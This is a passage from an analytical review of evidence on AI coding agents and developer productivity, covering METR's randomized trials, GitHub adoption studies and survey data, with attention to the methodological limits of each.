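*The Agent Learning Curve* (2026), a practitioner's guide to Codex, gives the most specific estimate of how long competence takes, at about 50 hours of deliberate practice with one tool, or roughly 11 weeks at an hour a day. The evidence for this is thin. The guide cites a software vendor's commentary on METR's 2025 trial, so the estimate may well be based on a single participant, who worked faster with AI and was the only one with more than 50 hours' experience of the AI code editor Cursor. The guide also says that users slow down in weeks three and four, but the figure it gives for this is METR's average for the whole trial.

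Even a sound estimate in hours would translate into very different numbers of weeks for different people. Anthropic reports in its study of expertise that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so 50 hours would take two and a half weeks at that rate. A bookkeeper who uses an agent for two hours a week would need about six months. Someone who started recently can therefore soon have more practice than an early adopter who rarely uses the tool.

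Developers' own reports suggest that improvement takes months. Engineering Enablement's *The AI efficiency plateau* used survey data from more than 500 companies, collected between May 2025 and April 2026, in which developers estimated how many hours a week AI coding assistants saved them. Nearly a third of those who first reported saving less than four hours later reported six or more. Of all the developers who reached six hours, 69.7% did so in less than two quarters, and 66.1% of them later reported lower savings.

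Both percentages need careful interpretation. A year of data can't include anyone who takes longer than a year, so it makes learning look faster than it is. Some of the later decline is also inevitable when people's estimates vary. A developer who actually saves five hours a week but reports anything from three to seven will eventually appear to reach the top group and then leave it. Engineering Enablement suggests other reasons for the decline, including that people start to compare themselves with their new normal or run out of easy tasks to hand over.

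Records of output avoid these problems. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, in the second week of January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never used either tool to estimate what these engineers would have produced without the agents. Over almost four months, the agent users completed 24% more code changes than that estimate. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

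The gain didn't grow, even though the tools were improving, so engineers probably learned whatever they did from using these agents within the first few weeks. But they had already used Copilot in their code editors for several years, more recently with an agent, and may have done much of their learning there. The count also treats every completed change as equal, so it would miss engineers learning to take on bigger jobs. Microsoft sells one of the two tools, so it has an interest in gains that last, though not obviously in gains that stop growing.

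Training in agents might help people improve faster, but there appears to be no published randomized trial that measures this. *The Agent Learning Curve* cites a finding from Instruqt, a company that sells hands-on training, that developers who learn this way are 50% more likely to become productive within two months. Some of that difference may arise because keener developers choose hands-on training. The robotics engineers had only a short introduction each day, which Fares and Herbold concluded was not enough.

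### How long a head start lasts

The evidence suggests that users improve quickly for some weeks and then level off, at least if they are programmers who use an agent every day. In the earlier hypothetical example, a veteran whose chat skills carried over could wait 1.4 months before losing the head start, about a fifth of the time the newcomer took to close 90% of the gap to full skill. The table applies the same proportion to other learning speeds.

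| Time to close 90% of the gap | Longest delay before the chat veteran's head start is gone |
|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks (50 hours at 20 hours a week) | 4 days |
| 11 weeks (50 hours at about an hour a day) | 2 weeks |
| 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 1 year | 11 weeks |

That users close 90% of the gap in 50 hours is a guess, but even if learning took a whole year, chat experience would make up for less than three months of delay. By the same arithmetic, someone who started using agents in January 2026 and practised regularly has little advantage by the end of the year over someone who started in June, unless the early starter used the time to build a better workflow.

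Users can also stop improving while their skill is still low. The robotics engineers seem to have reached such a plateau, and more weeks of giving the agent commas to fix would not have helped them improve. Two groups can then perform equally because neither has learned to use the agent well, and users who get better instruction will overtake both.

Some veterans also give up long before they have had 50 hours of practice. In a part of the Microsoft study that covered only Copilot CLI, engineers who had used Copilot's autocomplete or chat on more than 60 days in the previous three months had 83% higher odds of trying the agent than engineers who had used neither. But earlier Copilot users who tried the agent had 12 to 15% lower odds of using it on at least five of their first 14 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to, while those without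 one had more reason to persist.

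## Trials of experienced developers and the part played by inexperience

The estimate that it takes 50 hours to learn to use an agent probably goes back to one programmer in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The trial is better known for finding that experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI. Critics replied that the programmers had not yet learned to use the tool. Nearly all the programmers had used chat assistants, but most were new to this tool, so the argument is largely about how much skill carries over from chat to agents.

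### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task, so they could not tailor the tasks to the tool.

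On tasks that allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, which combined autocomplete, a chat window and an interactive agent. They mainly used it with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

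Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but by the developers' estimates the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Errors in the reported times don't explain the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings.

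### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Before each task, the developers predicted, on average, that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, an estimate that was wrong by 39 percentage points. Economists and machine learning experts who had read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

The developers could choose not to use AI, so anyone who knew its real effect on each task and cared only about speed would have lost no time. Some may have cared about effort as well, since one said working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But Becker and colleagues think over-optimism probably led the developers to use AI when it didn't help.

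The recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. They also spent a somewhat larger share doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt with AI before deleting it and doing the job by hand. Typing less may feel like saving time, though the trial did not test that explanation.

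The developers were much better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at judging its overall effect. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of their time, it did not slow them down, and the smaller the saving they expected, the more time they lost. A developer who had used AI only for the most promising tasks would have taken about as long as without it. Learning to direct an agent therefore includes learning when not to use one, and people who believe that AI always saves time have little reason to learn this.

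AI also seemed to help least with the work the developers knew best. One said of the specialised code they maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, and said facts like this were very hard to give the model. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in code they don't know.

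### The argument about inexperience

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, argued that the trial had measured people learning an unfamiliar tool. He pointed out that only one of the 16 developers had used Cursor for more than a week's worth of working hours. David Rein, one of the trial's researchers, answered that 14 of them had spent at least ten hours with language models, and half of those more than a hundred. Shear replied that they really disagreed about how similar the skills were. He thought that using Cursor well was a separate skill from talking to ChatGPT while programming and expected little to carry over, whereas the researchers thought the two skills were similar.

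The researchers reported that 93% of the developers had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44%, or seven people, had used Cursor. In a half-hour introductory call, each developer had to show that they could ask Cursor's agent for a change, accept it and undo it. METR also emailed occasional tips, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files.

If Shear is right, the slowdown is the dip that the economic models predict after a change of tool, and it should shrink with practice. Becker and colleagues found no sign that it does. The seven developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and the slowdown stayed about the same when the researchers excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI.

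These checks would probably have shown a dramatic improvement but could easily have missed a moderate one. Only nine developers did more than eight tasks with AI, so leaving out everyone's first eight leaves 29 of the 136 AI tasks. By a rough calculation from the published interval, an estimate from so few tasks has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. The average developer spent only about 17 hours on AI tasks during the trial. If 50 hours of practice closes 90% of the gap to full skill, 17 hours closes a little over half of it.

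There is even less evidence about highly experienced users. When the researchers grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, they saw no clear improvement up to 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, but all of those tasks came from one developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks moves the estimated effect of AI for the most experienced group to about zero.

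All the evidence for a benefit after 50 hours comes from two developers, one faster with AI and one slower. Even the faster developer's result is hard to interpret, because the trial compared each developer's speed with AI to their own speed without it. Someone who has relied on AI for a long time may have become slower at working by hand, which would make AI look more helpful even if they had not become better at using it.

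How people used the AI may have mattered more than how long they had used it. Quentin Anthony reported being 38% faster with AI, the best result among the 16 participants. He thought others had kept pressing the AI to solve the whole problem in one go and had got distracted while it worked. The extra idle time in the recordings is consistent with the distraction he described.

The trial is at most suggestive about whether skill with chat transfers to agents. These developers had tens or hundreds of hours of experience with chat, but they were not faster with Cursor on code they knew well. Nearly all of them had used chat, so there was no group of newcomers to compare them with. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI tasks and its chat window on 48%, so some of the lost time may have come from chat.

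A trial with different developers might have found a different result. A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates how different by assuming that trials of AI vary as much as trials in medicine and economics do. On those assumptions, there is about a 70 to 80% chance that AI slowed developers down on average in early 2025. With the variation seen in economics, a repeat with other people and projects could plausibly find anything from work taking 2.8 times as long to work going 2.4 times as fast. The range is this wide mostly because of the assumption, since a single trial cannot show how much trials differ. Still, the range helps explain how a careful trial and many users' reports of large gains could both be accurate.

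### The late-2025 trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It randomised tasks in the same way as the first trial. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they did more than 800 tasks on 143 projects. The new developers' projects included smaller and younger ones, which should be easier for AI to work on.

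| Developers | When | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls these results very weak evidence of how much more. The evidence is weak mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, but it attributes this reluctance more to developers' higher expectations of AI than to the lower pay.

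Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours without AI. Keeping back such tasks can lower the saving measured in a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours and the other five to nine. If the trial included all ten, the measured saving would be 45%. It would fall to 30% if the developer kept back three of the five tasks best suited to AI, and to 10% if the developer kept back all five.

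Agents also made time difficult to record. A developer might spend ten minutes briefing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 40 minutes it runs. If the job takes an hour by hand, reporting ten minutes gives a saving of 83%, while reporting 50 gives 17%. Some participants told METR that they found it hard to judge how much time to report.

Other problems are less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, work without AI looks faster than it is. Some said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, so the two sets of finished tasks aren't quite comparable.

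METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time that AI saves these developers. The bias is a particular problem for the claim about recent adopters, because the late-2025 trial is most likely to be missing people who have reorganised their work around agents. It therefore provides the least evidence about the people whose gains might be largest. The original trial may have had a milder version of the same problem, since one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again if it meant doing half of their work without AI.

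### Why the returning developers changed

The ten returning developers came from a group that was 19% slower with AI, and when they returned they were 18% faster with it. Based on the published intervals, if the ten had started out like the other six, chance alone would produce a change this large only about 2% of the time. Something probably changed, and it could have been the developers, the tools or the sample.

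Learning is a plausible reason, since most of the original developers kept using Cursor and could have had several months of practice by August. That is long enough to learn an agent well if the estimates in the previous section are roughly right. But the models and the agents built around them also improved over those months.

The new recruits could in principle help to separate learning from better tools, since they had the same tools as the returning developers. They saved only 4% of their time, compared with 18% for the returning developers, although their projects should have suited AI better. The returning developers might have learned something extra, perhaps during the original trial. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in three. METR also did not select the recruits for being new to agents, so the two groups may have had similar amounts of practice.

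Selection could have biased the result in either direction. Developers who had come to depend on AI were probably the least willing to return, which would make the ten who did look less improved than all 16 were. But the six who didn't return may have been the ones AI slowed most in the original trial, in which case their absence would explain part of the apparent improvement. METR has published the data from both trials, so a researcher could compare the ten developers' results across the two.

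Better tools are probably the main reason for the improvement, because both the returning developers and the new recruits did better in late 2025 than the developers of early 2025. The results give little support to the idea that early users fall behind, since the returning developers had been early users of both chat and an agentic editor and did no worse with agents than the new recruits.

### Differences between tasks and between developers

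TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to check whether an average of a few per cent could hide large gains for some tasks or people. AI cut the time per task by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. As in early 2025, the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

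TFD tried several cutoffs and chose one hour partly because it made the difference larger. It also gives no margin of error. The difference between 12% and 5% could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance.

TFD also estimated an effect for each developer, using a model that pulls individual results towards the average to reduce the influence of luck. The developer with the largest gain saved 25% of their time, which is equivalent to doing a third more tasks in the same time. That is a useful gain, but far less than the multiples that advocates of agents describe. The variation between developers is some evidence that results depend on the user, though they also worked on different projects, and some projects suit AI better than others.

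To adjust for missing tasks and people, TFD assumed that half of each were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best of those that remained. Adding the 7-point difference between promising and ordinary tasks raises the sample's 6% to 13%, and the average of the two is about 10%. The same step for the best developer gives an average of about 28%. TFD's adjusted estimate is roughly 20%, halfway between those two averages.

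TFD offers this as a rough guide, and the assumptions lean towards a large effect. The true effect could still exceed 20%, because the calculation assumes every absent developer is like the best one in the trial, and the keenest agent users may gain more than anyone who was willing to take part. No reanalysis can recover the time savings of people who were never in the data. Output counts from GitHub include such people and show much larger gains, though they measure output rather than time saved.

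### What technical workers report about themselves

A survey can include people who would refuse to join a trial. METR's survey, published in May 2026, had 349 respondents, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

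On average, the survey respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months and agents for seven, so most had started with other AI tools and moved to agents later. Newcomers would have to overtake people like these, but the survey had no comparable group that had started with agents.

METR also asked them to compare different years. The typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of the original trial, when developers felt faster with AI but were slower. The respondents were different people doing different work, and value is not the same as speed, but the trial is still some reason to doubt their recollection of that month.

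METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains:

- Its own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed and corrected for it.
- Seven people gave a factor of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It thought that one of the other five really did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though probably not work of ten times the value.
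- Only about 2% of the people whom METR contacted by email replied, and those who gain most from AI may have been keener to answer.

People may also have answered differently with more time to think. METR checked whether the answers were consistent, for instance by asking about value in several ways, and removed ten of the original 359 respondents for giving too many contradictory or impossible answers. The remaining answers were fairly consistent, but they could still be wrong.

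The typical respondent also said that they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considers this weak evidence of a large productivity gain. It used an AI model to estimate each person's salary, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employees are also an odd group to ask, since the employer usually gets most of the benefit of their extra work. And AI can be worth paying for because it makes work less tiring, whether or not it makes it faster.

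Working three times as fast means saving 67% of the time. If the respondents overestimated the saving by 40 percentage points, as the developers did in early 2025, the real saving would be about 27%, and they would be working about 1.4 times as fast. That error may have changed since then. Better tools may have brought the real saving closer to what people feel, but runs of several agents at once are harder to judge than a single task.

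### Measuring without taking AI away

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

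This pilot avoids the worst problems of the late-2025 trial because participants couldn't hold back suitable tasks and keen AI users had no reason to stay away. Like Merali's trial, it isolates the effect of model improvement. However, it used a single task with a clear score, speeding up a script, which is the kind of work AI does well. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

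If a newer model can nearly double someone's speed on such a task, a veteran who still uses last year's model may lose more by doing so than they would gain from several months of extra practice. The pilot didn't test whether people who knew one of the models well got more out of it.

METR also studied a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The published version lacks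 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

A company's pace depends on more than how fast its staff work, including its computing power and the number of agents it runs without supervision, so a doubling of that pace doesn't mean that each researcher works twice as fast. METR's trials of individual developers remain more direct evidence of what a person gains from AI, but the latest one comparing work with and without AI predates the strongest agents of 2026.

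## Gains from autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents compared

METR's trials could not include people who refuse to work without agents, but those people leave records on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers, from 2022 to early 2026, to estimate how much each generation of coding tools added to their output. The data therefore include people using the much better models that were released at the end of 2025.

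### Three generations of tools on GitHub

The researchers needed to know when each person started using a tool. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them confidential records for Copilot, covering autocomplete in 2022 and the interactive agent in 2025. For Codex and Copilot's autonomous agent, they used the labels these tools add to their own work. For Claude Code, they used the first time someone created or edited a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of a conversation.

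The researchers matched each adopter with someone from a year earlier who had never adopted any of these tools and had submitted work for review on the same date or in the same week. Among the candidates, they chose the one whose number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. They then compared how each person's output changed relative to their own average in those 11 weeks.

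| Gain in commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (Copilot, 2022) | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Interactive agents, all | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Interactive: Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
| Interactive: Copilot | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| Interactive: Codex | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| Autonomous agents, all | 85% | 44% | 34% |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last column, because people are unusually active when they take up any new tool. They measured this burst with two products that contain no AI: GitHub Pro, a paid plan, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. In the first week, developers made 137% more commits than expected with GitHub Pro and 413% more with Docker. By weeks 21 to 30, the gain was 14% for GitHub Pro, which could be chance, and 23% for Docker. Docker may well make people more productive, but even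 if its whole 23% came from busy people taking up new tools, interactive agents would still have raised commits by about 86%.

The study's headline result comes from adding up the last column. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three tools. The study did not follow anyone through all three stages. The autocomplete figure comes from people who started in 2022 and the others from people who started in 2025. If the 2025 group were already using autocomplete, the gains should be multiplied instead of added, which would give about 230%. The ranking of the tools is more reliable than the total.

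The division of the gains between interactive and autonomous agents is also uncertain. The 34% includes only commits that autonomous agents made themselves, and the study attributes any increase in a person's other commits to interactive agents. If a developer hands one job to an autonomous agent and writes more code in the time saved, the extra commits count as a gain from interactive agents.

The table has no row for chat because the researchers could not tell who was using it for code. But they compared agent users with developers working in 2024, when chat and autocomplete were common, so the gains from agents are roughly gains over ordinary practice that year. These results are therefore the largest body of evidence for the weak reading of the claim, that agent users outperform people who still only chat.

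The records cover only public projects. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, this method finds about 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, though about 73% of those people's use was public. The search for Claude Code users also covered only projects owned by people who had been active on GitHub since before 2020, so this sample probably includes few of the junior developers who Yegge thought were learning agents fastest.

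### Better models or better users

The gain from interactive agents fell from 115% to 90% and then recovered to 109%. People might have learned to use the agents better, or the agents might have improved. The mix of people also changed, since the data stop in early February 2026 and only those who had started by early September 2025 could reach week 21. This is the problem of separating tenure, date and start date again, and Demirer and colleagues tackled it in four steps:

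1. They kept only the people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025. Everyone in this group started at almost the same time, so a change in the average can't come from later starters joining.
2. They plotted the group's gain against the calendar and marked the releases of Anthropic's strongest models. The gain fell and levelled off while Opus 4 (May) and Opus 4.1 (August) were the newest, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November.
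3. They did the same for people who took up Copilot's autocomplete in its first three weeks in 2022. As far as the researchers know, its model did not change until February 2023. After the initial burst, the gain did not grow.
4. They concluded that better models, more than practice, drive the growth in gains from interactive agents.

The timing is good evidence that Opus 4.5 mattered. People who had used Claude Code for nine months had no other obvious reason to get much better at it within the same few weeks. Demirer and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that Cursor users sent its agent 44% more messages a week after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out. But the output of early Claude Code users did not visibly rise after the two earlier launches. Either those models were smaller improvements or the end of the initial burst hid their effect.

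The comparison with autocomplete is much weaker evidence about practice. Autocomplete users mainly decide whether to accept a suggestion, so they have little to learn. We would therefore expect a flat line for autocomplete whether or not people improve with agents, which require them to write briefs, choose what to delegate and check the results.

An initial burst can also hide learning. Suppose that enthusiasm adds 60 points to a developer's gain in the first month and nothing by the fourth, while skill adds nothing in the first month and 40 points by the fourth. The measured gain would fall by 20 points, although the developer had become much more skilled. For the two products without AI, the burst was mostly over after about five weeks. If it had been equally short for Claude Code, it could have hidden learning only in the first month or so, but the gain from Claude Code was still falling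 between weeks 1–10 and weeks 11–20.

The people who took up each tool also differed. Autocomplete users averaged about 18 commits a week before adopting the tool, compared with about 6 for agent users, partly because the researchers had to choose autocomplete users who were active in the week they subscribed. People who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks were presumably enthusiasts, who might have learned what they could within days or started with more skill than later users would.

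Practice and better models may also depend on each other. In the image experiments by Jahani and colleagues, people who kept their old prompts after an upgrade lost about half of its benefit in one task and almost none in another. The early Claude Code users may have gained so much from Opus 4.5 because they had months of experience with agents. Researchers could test this by comparing them with people who started in the week before its release. Both groups would have had the same model in December, so if the newcomers matched the users with nine months of practice, that would be good evidence that the practice was worth little. The groups could still differ in other ways, because the early users had chosen to start early.

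The study sets a rough limit on the value of practice. The early users' gain showed no clear rise between the summer and late November, so anything they were still learning added too little to show in their commits. This agrees with the Microsoft study, in which the gain from agents did not grow after the first weeks. Among the three interactive agents, the gain rose between weeks 11–20 and weeks 21–30 for Claude Code and Codex but not for Copilot, although all three groups of users had the same extra practice. If practice mattered most, the gain should have risen for all three, unless Copilot's users had less to learn or learned less.

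Model improvement can also make experience out of date. In March, a firm's agents might complete a quarter of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they might complete half. Part of that rise might come from staff learning which jobs to hand over and how to describe them. But someone who first used an agent in October would get the better model straight away, without remembering that such jobs usually failed in the spring.

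### From lines of code to finished software

More commits do not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer and colleagues followed the gains through six stages, each built from the one before: lines of code, files, commits, proposed changes that other programmers review, projects, and the releases that project owners package for users.

| Gain in weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
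|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Proposed changes | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 12% |

The gains shrink at nearly every stage. The main exception is that autonomous agents increased the number of proposed changes more than the number of commits, because they can submit changes for review themselves.

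The researchers explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what comes up from the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra reviewing. The higher it is, the more easily a large supply of code makes up for a shortage of reviewing. The rise at each stage is

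[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the factor by which output from the stage below has grown, σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which this stage's output rises when the stage below produces 1% more. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

Suppose an agent drafts reconciliations and the bookkeeper spends the same hours as before checking and signing them off. With θ = 0.75, the number signed off would rise as follows:

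| Drafts | Signed off if σ = 0.25 | Signed off if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | +43% | +68% |
| Eight times as many | +58% | +376% |
| Unlimited | +59% | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the drafts raises the total a good deal, but going from twice as many to eight times as many adds only 15 percentage points. No agent, however fast, could raise the total by more than 59% unless the bookkeeper also checked faster or spent more time checking.

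Software has five such steps between lines of code and releases, and each one shrinks the gain. If interactive agents helped only with writing lines, the formula would turn the 741% gain into 58% more files, 32% more commits, 20% more proposed changes, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The measured gains were two to three times as large at every stage, which suggests that agents also help with the later work. The researchers therefore think the gap between code written and software released may narrow as agents take on more of that work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't good at.

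The elasticity is a rough estimate. The researchers fitted two numbers to five autocomplete results and assumed those numbers were the same at every stage, and they describe the model as highly stylised. The formula also holds people's effort at the later stages fixed, but a bookkeeper who no longer drafts anything has more time for checking, and could do better than the formula predicts by reorganising the day.

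The Docker column is another reason for caution, because Docker contains no AI, yet its adopters also showed a very large rise in lines of code and a small one in releases. Some of the shrinkage from lines of code to releases therefore comes from how these counts change when people start something new. Subtracting Docker's 12% from the 20% rise in releases for interactive agents leaves 8%, which could be due to chance. The real effect on releases is probably between 8% and 20%, though it was still growing during the 30 weeks and might have grown further.

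Users have shown little sign of wanting the extra software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or people have no time to discover them. In either case, someone who produces eight times as much code with an agent is producing far less than eight times as much value.

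### A burst of speed with a lasting cost

The gains can also fade when the extra code becomes a burden. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that added a file of instructions for Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used monthly data up to August 2025.

The projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the advantage was gone after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, they added an average of 29% more lines, and their number of commits did not clearly change. The decline in code quality lasted, with an automatic checker finding 30% more possible faults and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rising by 42%.

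He et al. found that projects slow down as their code becomes more complex and collects more warnings. This cannot fully explain the lost speed, because they estimate that the code would have had to become about three times as complex to cancel out the gain from Cursor. They think many developers became frustrated and stopped using it. The speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. This might mean that people who keep improving their instructions keep their gains, but it might also just reflect that someone was working on the project in those months.

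This finding may be compatible with the large gains that Demirer and colleagues found after 30 weeks. He's data end before Opus 4.5, and early Claude Code users were not pulling further ahead during that period either. The two studies also measure different things, so a developer who uses an agent to start a second project would look more productive in one study, while the first project would look slower in the other. Some of the burst may have had nothing to do with Cursor, since people who took up Docker also increased their output considerably.

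Anyone who judges agents by the first month will therefore overestimate them. A bookkeeper who has an agent write a separate matching program for every customer might finish the March books much faster than usual, then spend June trying to work out what 40 slightly different programs do. A newcomer's early lead over a chat user could also shrink, unless the newcomer checks the agent's work well enough to keep such hard-to-understand programs from piling up.

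### Who gains most

Developers who had been less active gained most in percentage terms. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the quarter of developers with the fewest commits beforehand, compared with 62% in the most active quarter. Autocomplete raised commits by 85% in the least active quarter and 21% in the most active, and autonomous agents raised them by 105% and 7%.

These percentages start from very different levels. The least active quarter averaged 0.4 commits a week, so a rise of 217% is less than one extra commit. The most active quarter averaged 20.7, so a rise of 62% is about 13 extra commits. When the researchers used a method that gives more weight to people who produce a lot, they found that interactive agents raised commits by only 12% in the most active tenth. Regular contributors to large projects, like those whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial, may well have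 gained far less than the average of 109%.

Low activity doesn't always mean inexperience, since a senior engineer who spends the week in meetings may make only one commit, just as a student may. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, looked at experience more directly in *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), using data from tens of thousands of Cursor users. Cursor's summary, *The productivity impact of coding agents* by Schulz, reports that junior developers were more likely than senior ones to accept code from autocomplete, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, after controlling for role, sector and seniority. If the average developer accepted half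 of the agent's edits, the more experienced one would accept 53%.

Schulz suggests that experienced developers may be better at giving the agent context, more confident in judging its code, or more likely to give it clearly defined tasks. They were also more likely to make a plan before generating code. This fits the finding from Claude Code sessions that knowledge of the subject improves results. But accepting more code is only a rough sign of skill, because an experienced developer may get better code by writing a better brief, or may have become less careful about what to accept.

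Sarkar's study also measured the effect of agents on whole companies, by comparing 24 organisations that already used Cursor with 8 that did not, before and after Cursor made its agent the default. The number of changes merged into the Cursor users' software rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. The share of changes that developers later undid did not clearly change over the following six months, and the share that fixed bugs fell slightly. The average size of a change did not clearly change either, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

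The 24 organisations already had Cursor's earlier features, including autocomplete and chat, so much of the 39% gain probably came from existing AI users switching to agents. This is useful evidence against the idea that years with older tools leave people unable to benefit from agents. However, the figure is a company average that includes any new hires, so some long-time users of the older tools may still have struggled. The comparison group is also small, and Cursor has an interest in the result. Companies usually require someone to review each change, so they may have avoided some of the problems that He and colleagues found in open-source projects.

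Neither study has a good measure of how long developers have used AI. The more experienced developers in Sarkar's data might have started using chat earlier or later than their junior colleagues. The data do suggest that, among newcomers to agents, developers with long careers have an advantage over less experienced ones, and that this advantage is larger with agents than it was with autocomplete.

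### The same request to a chat assistant and an agent

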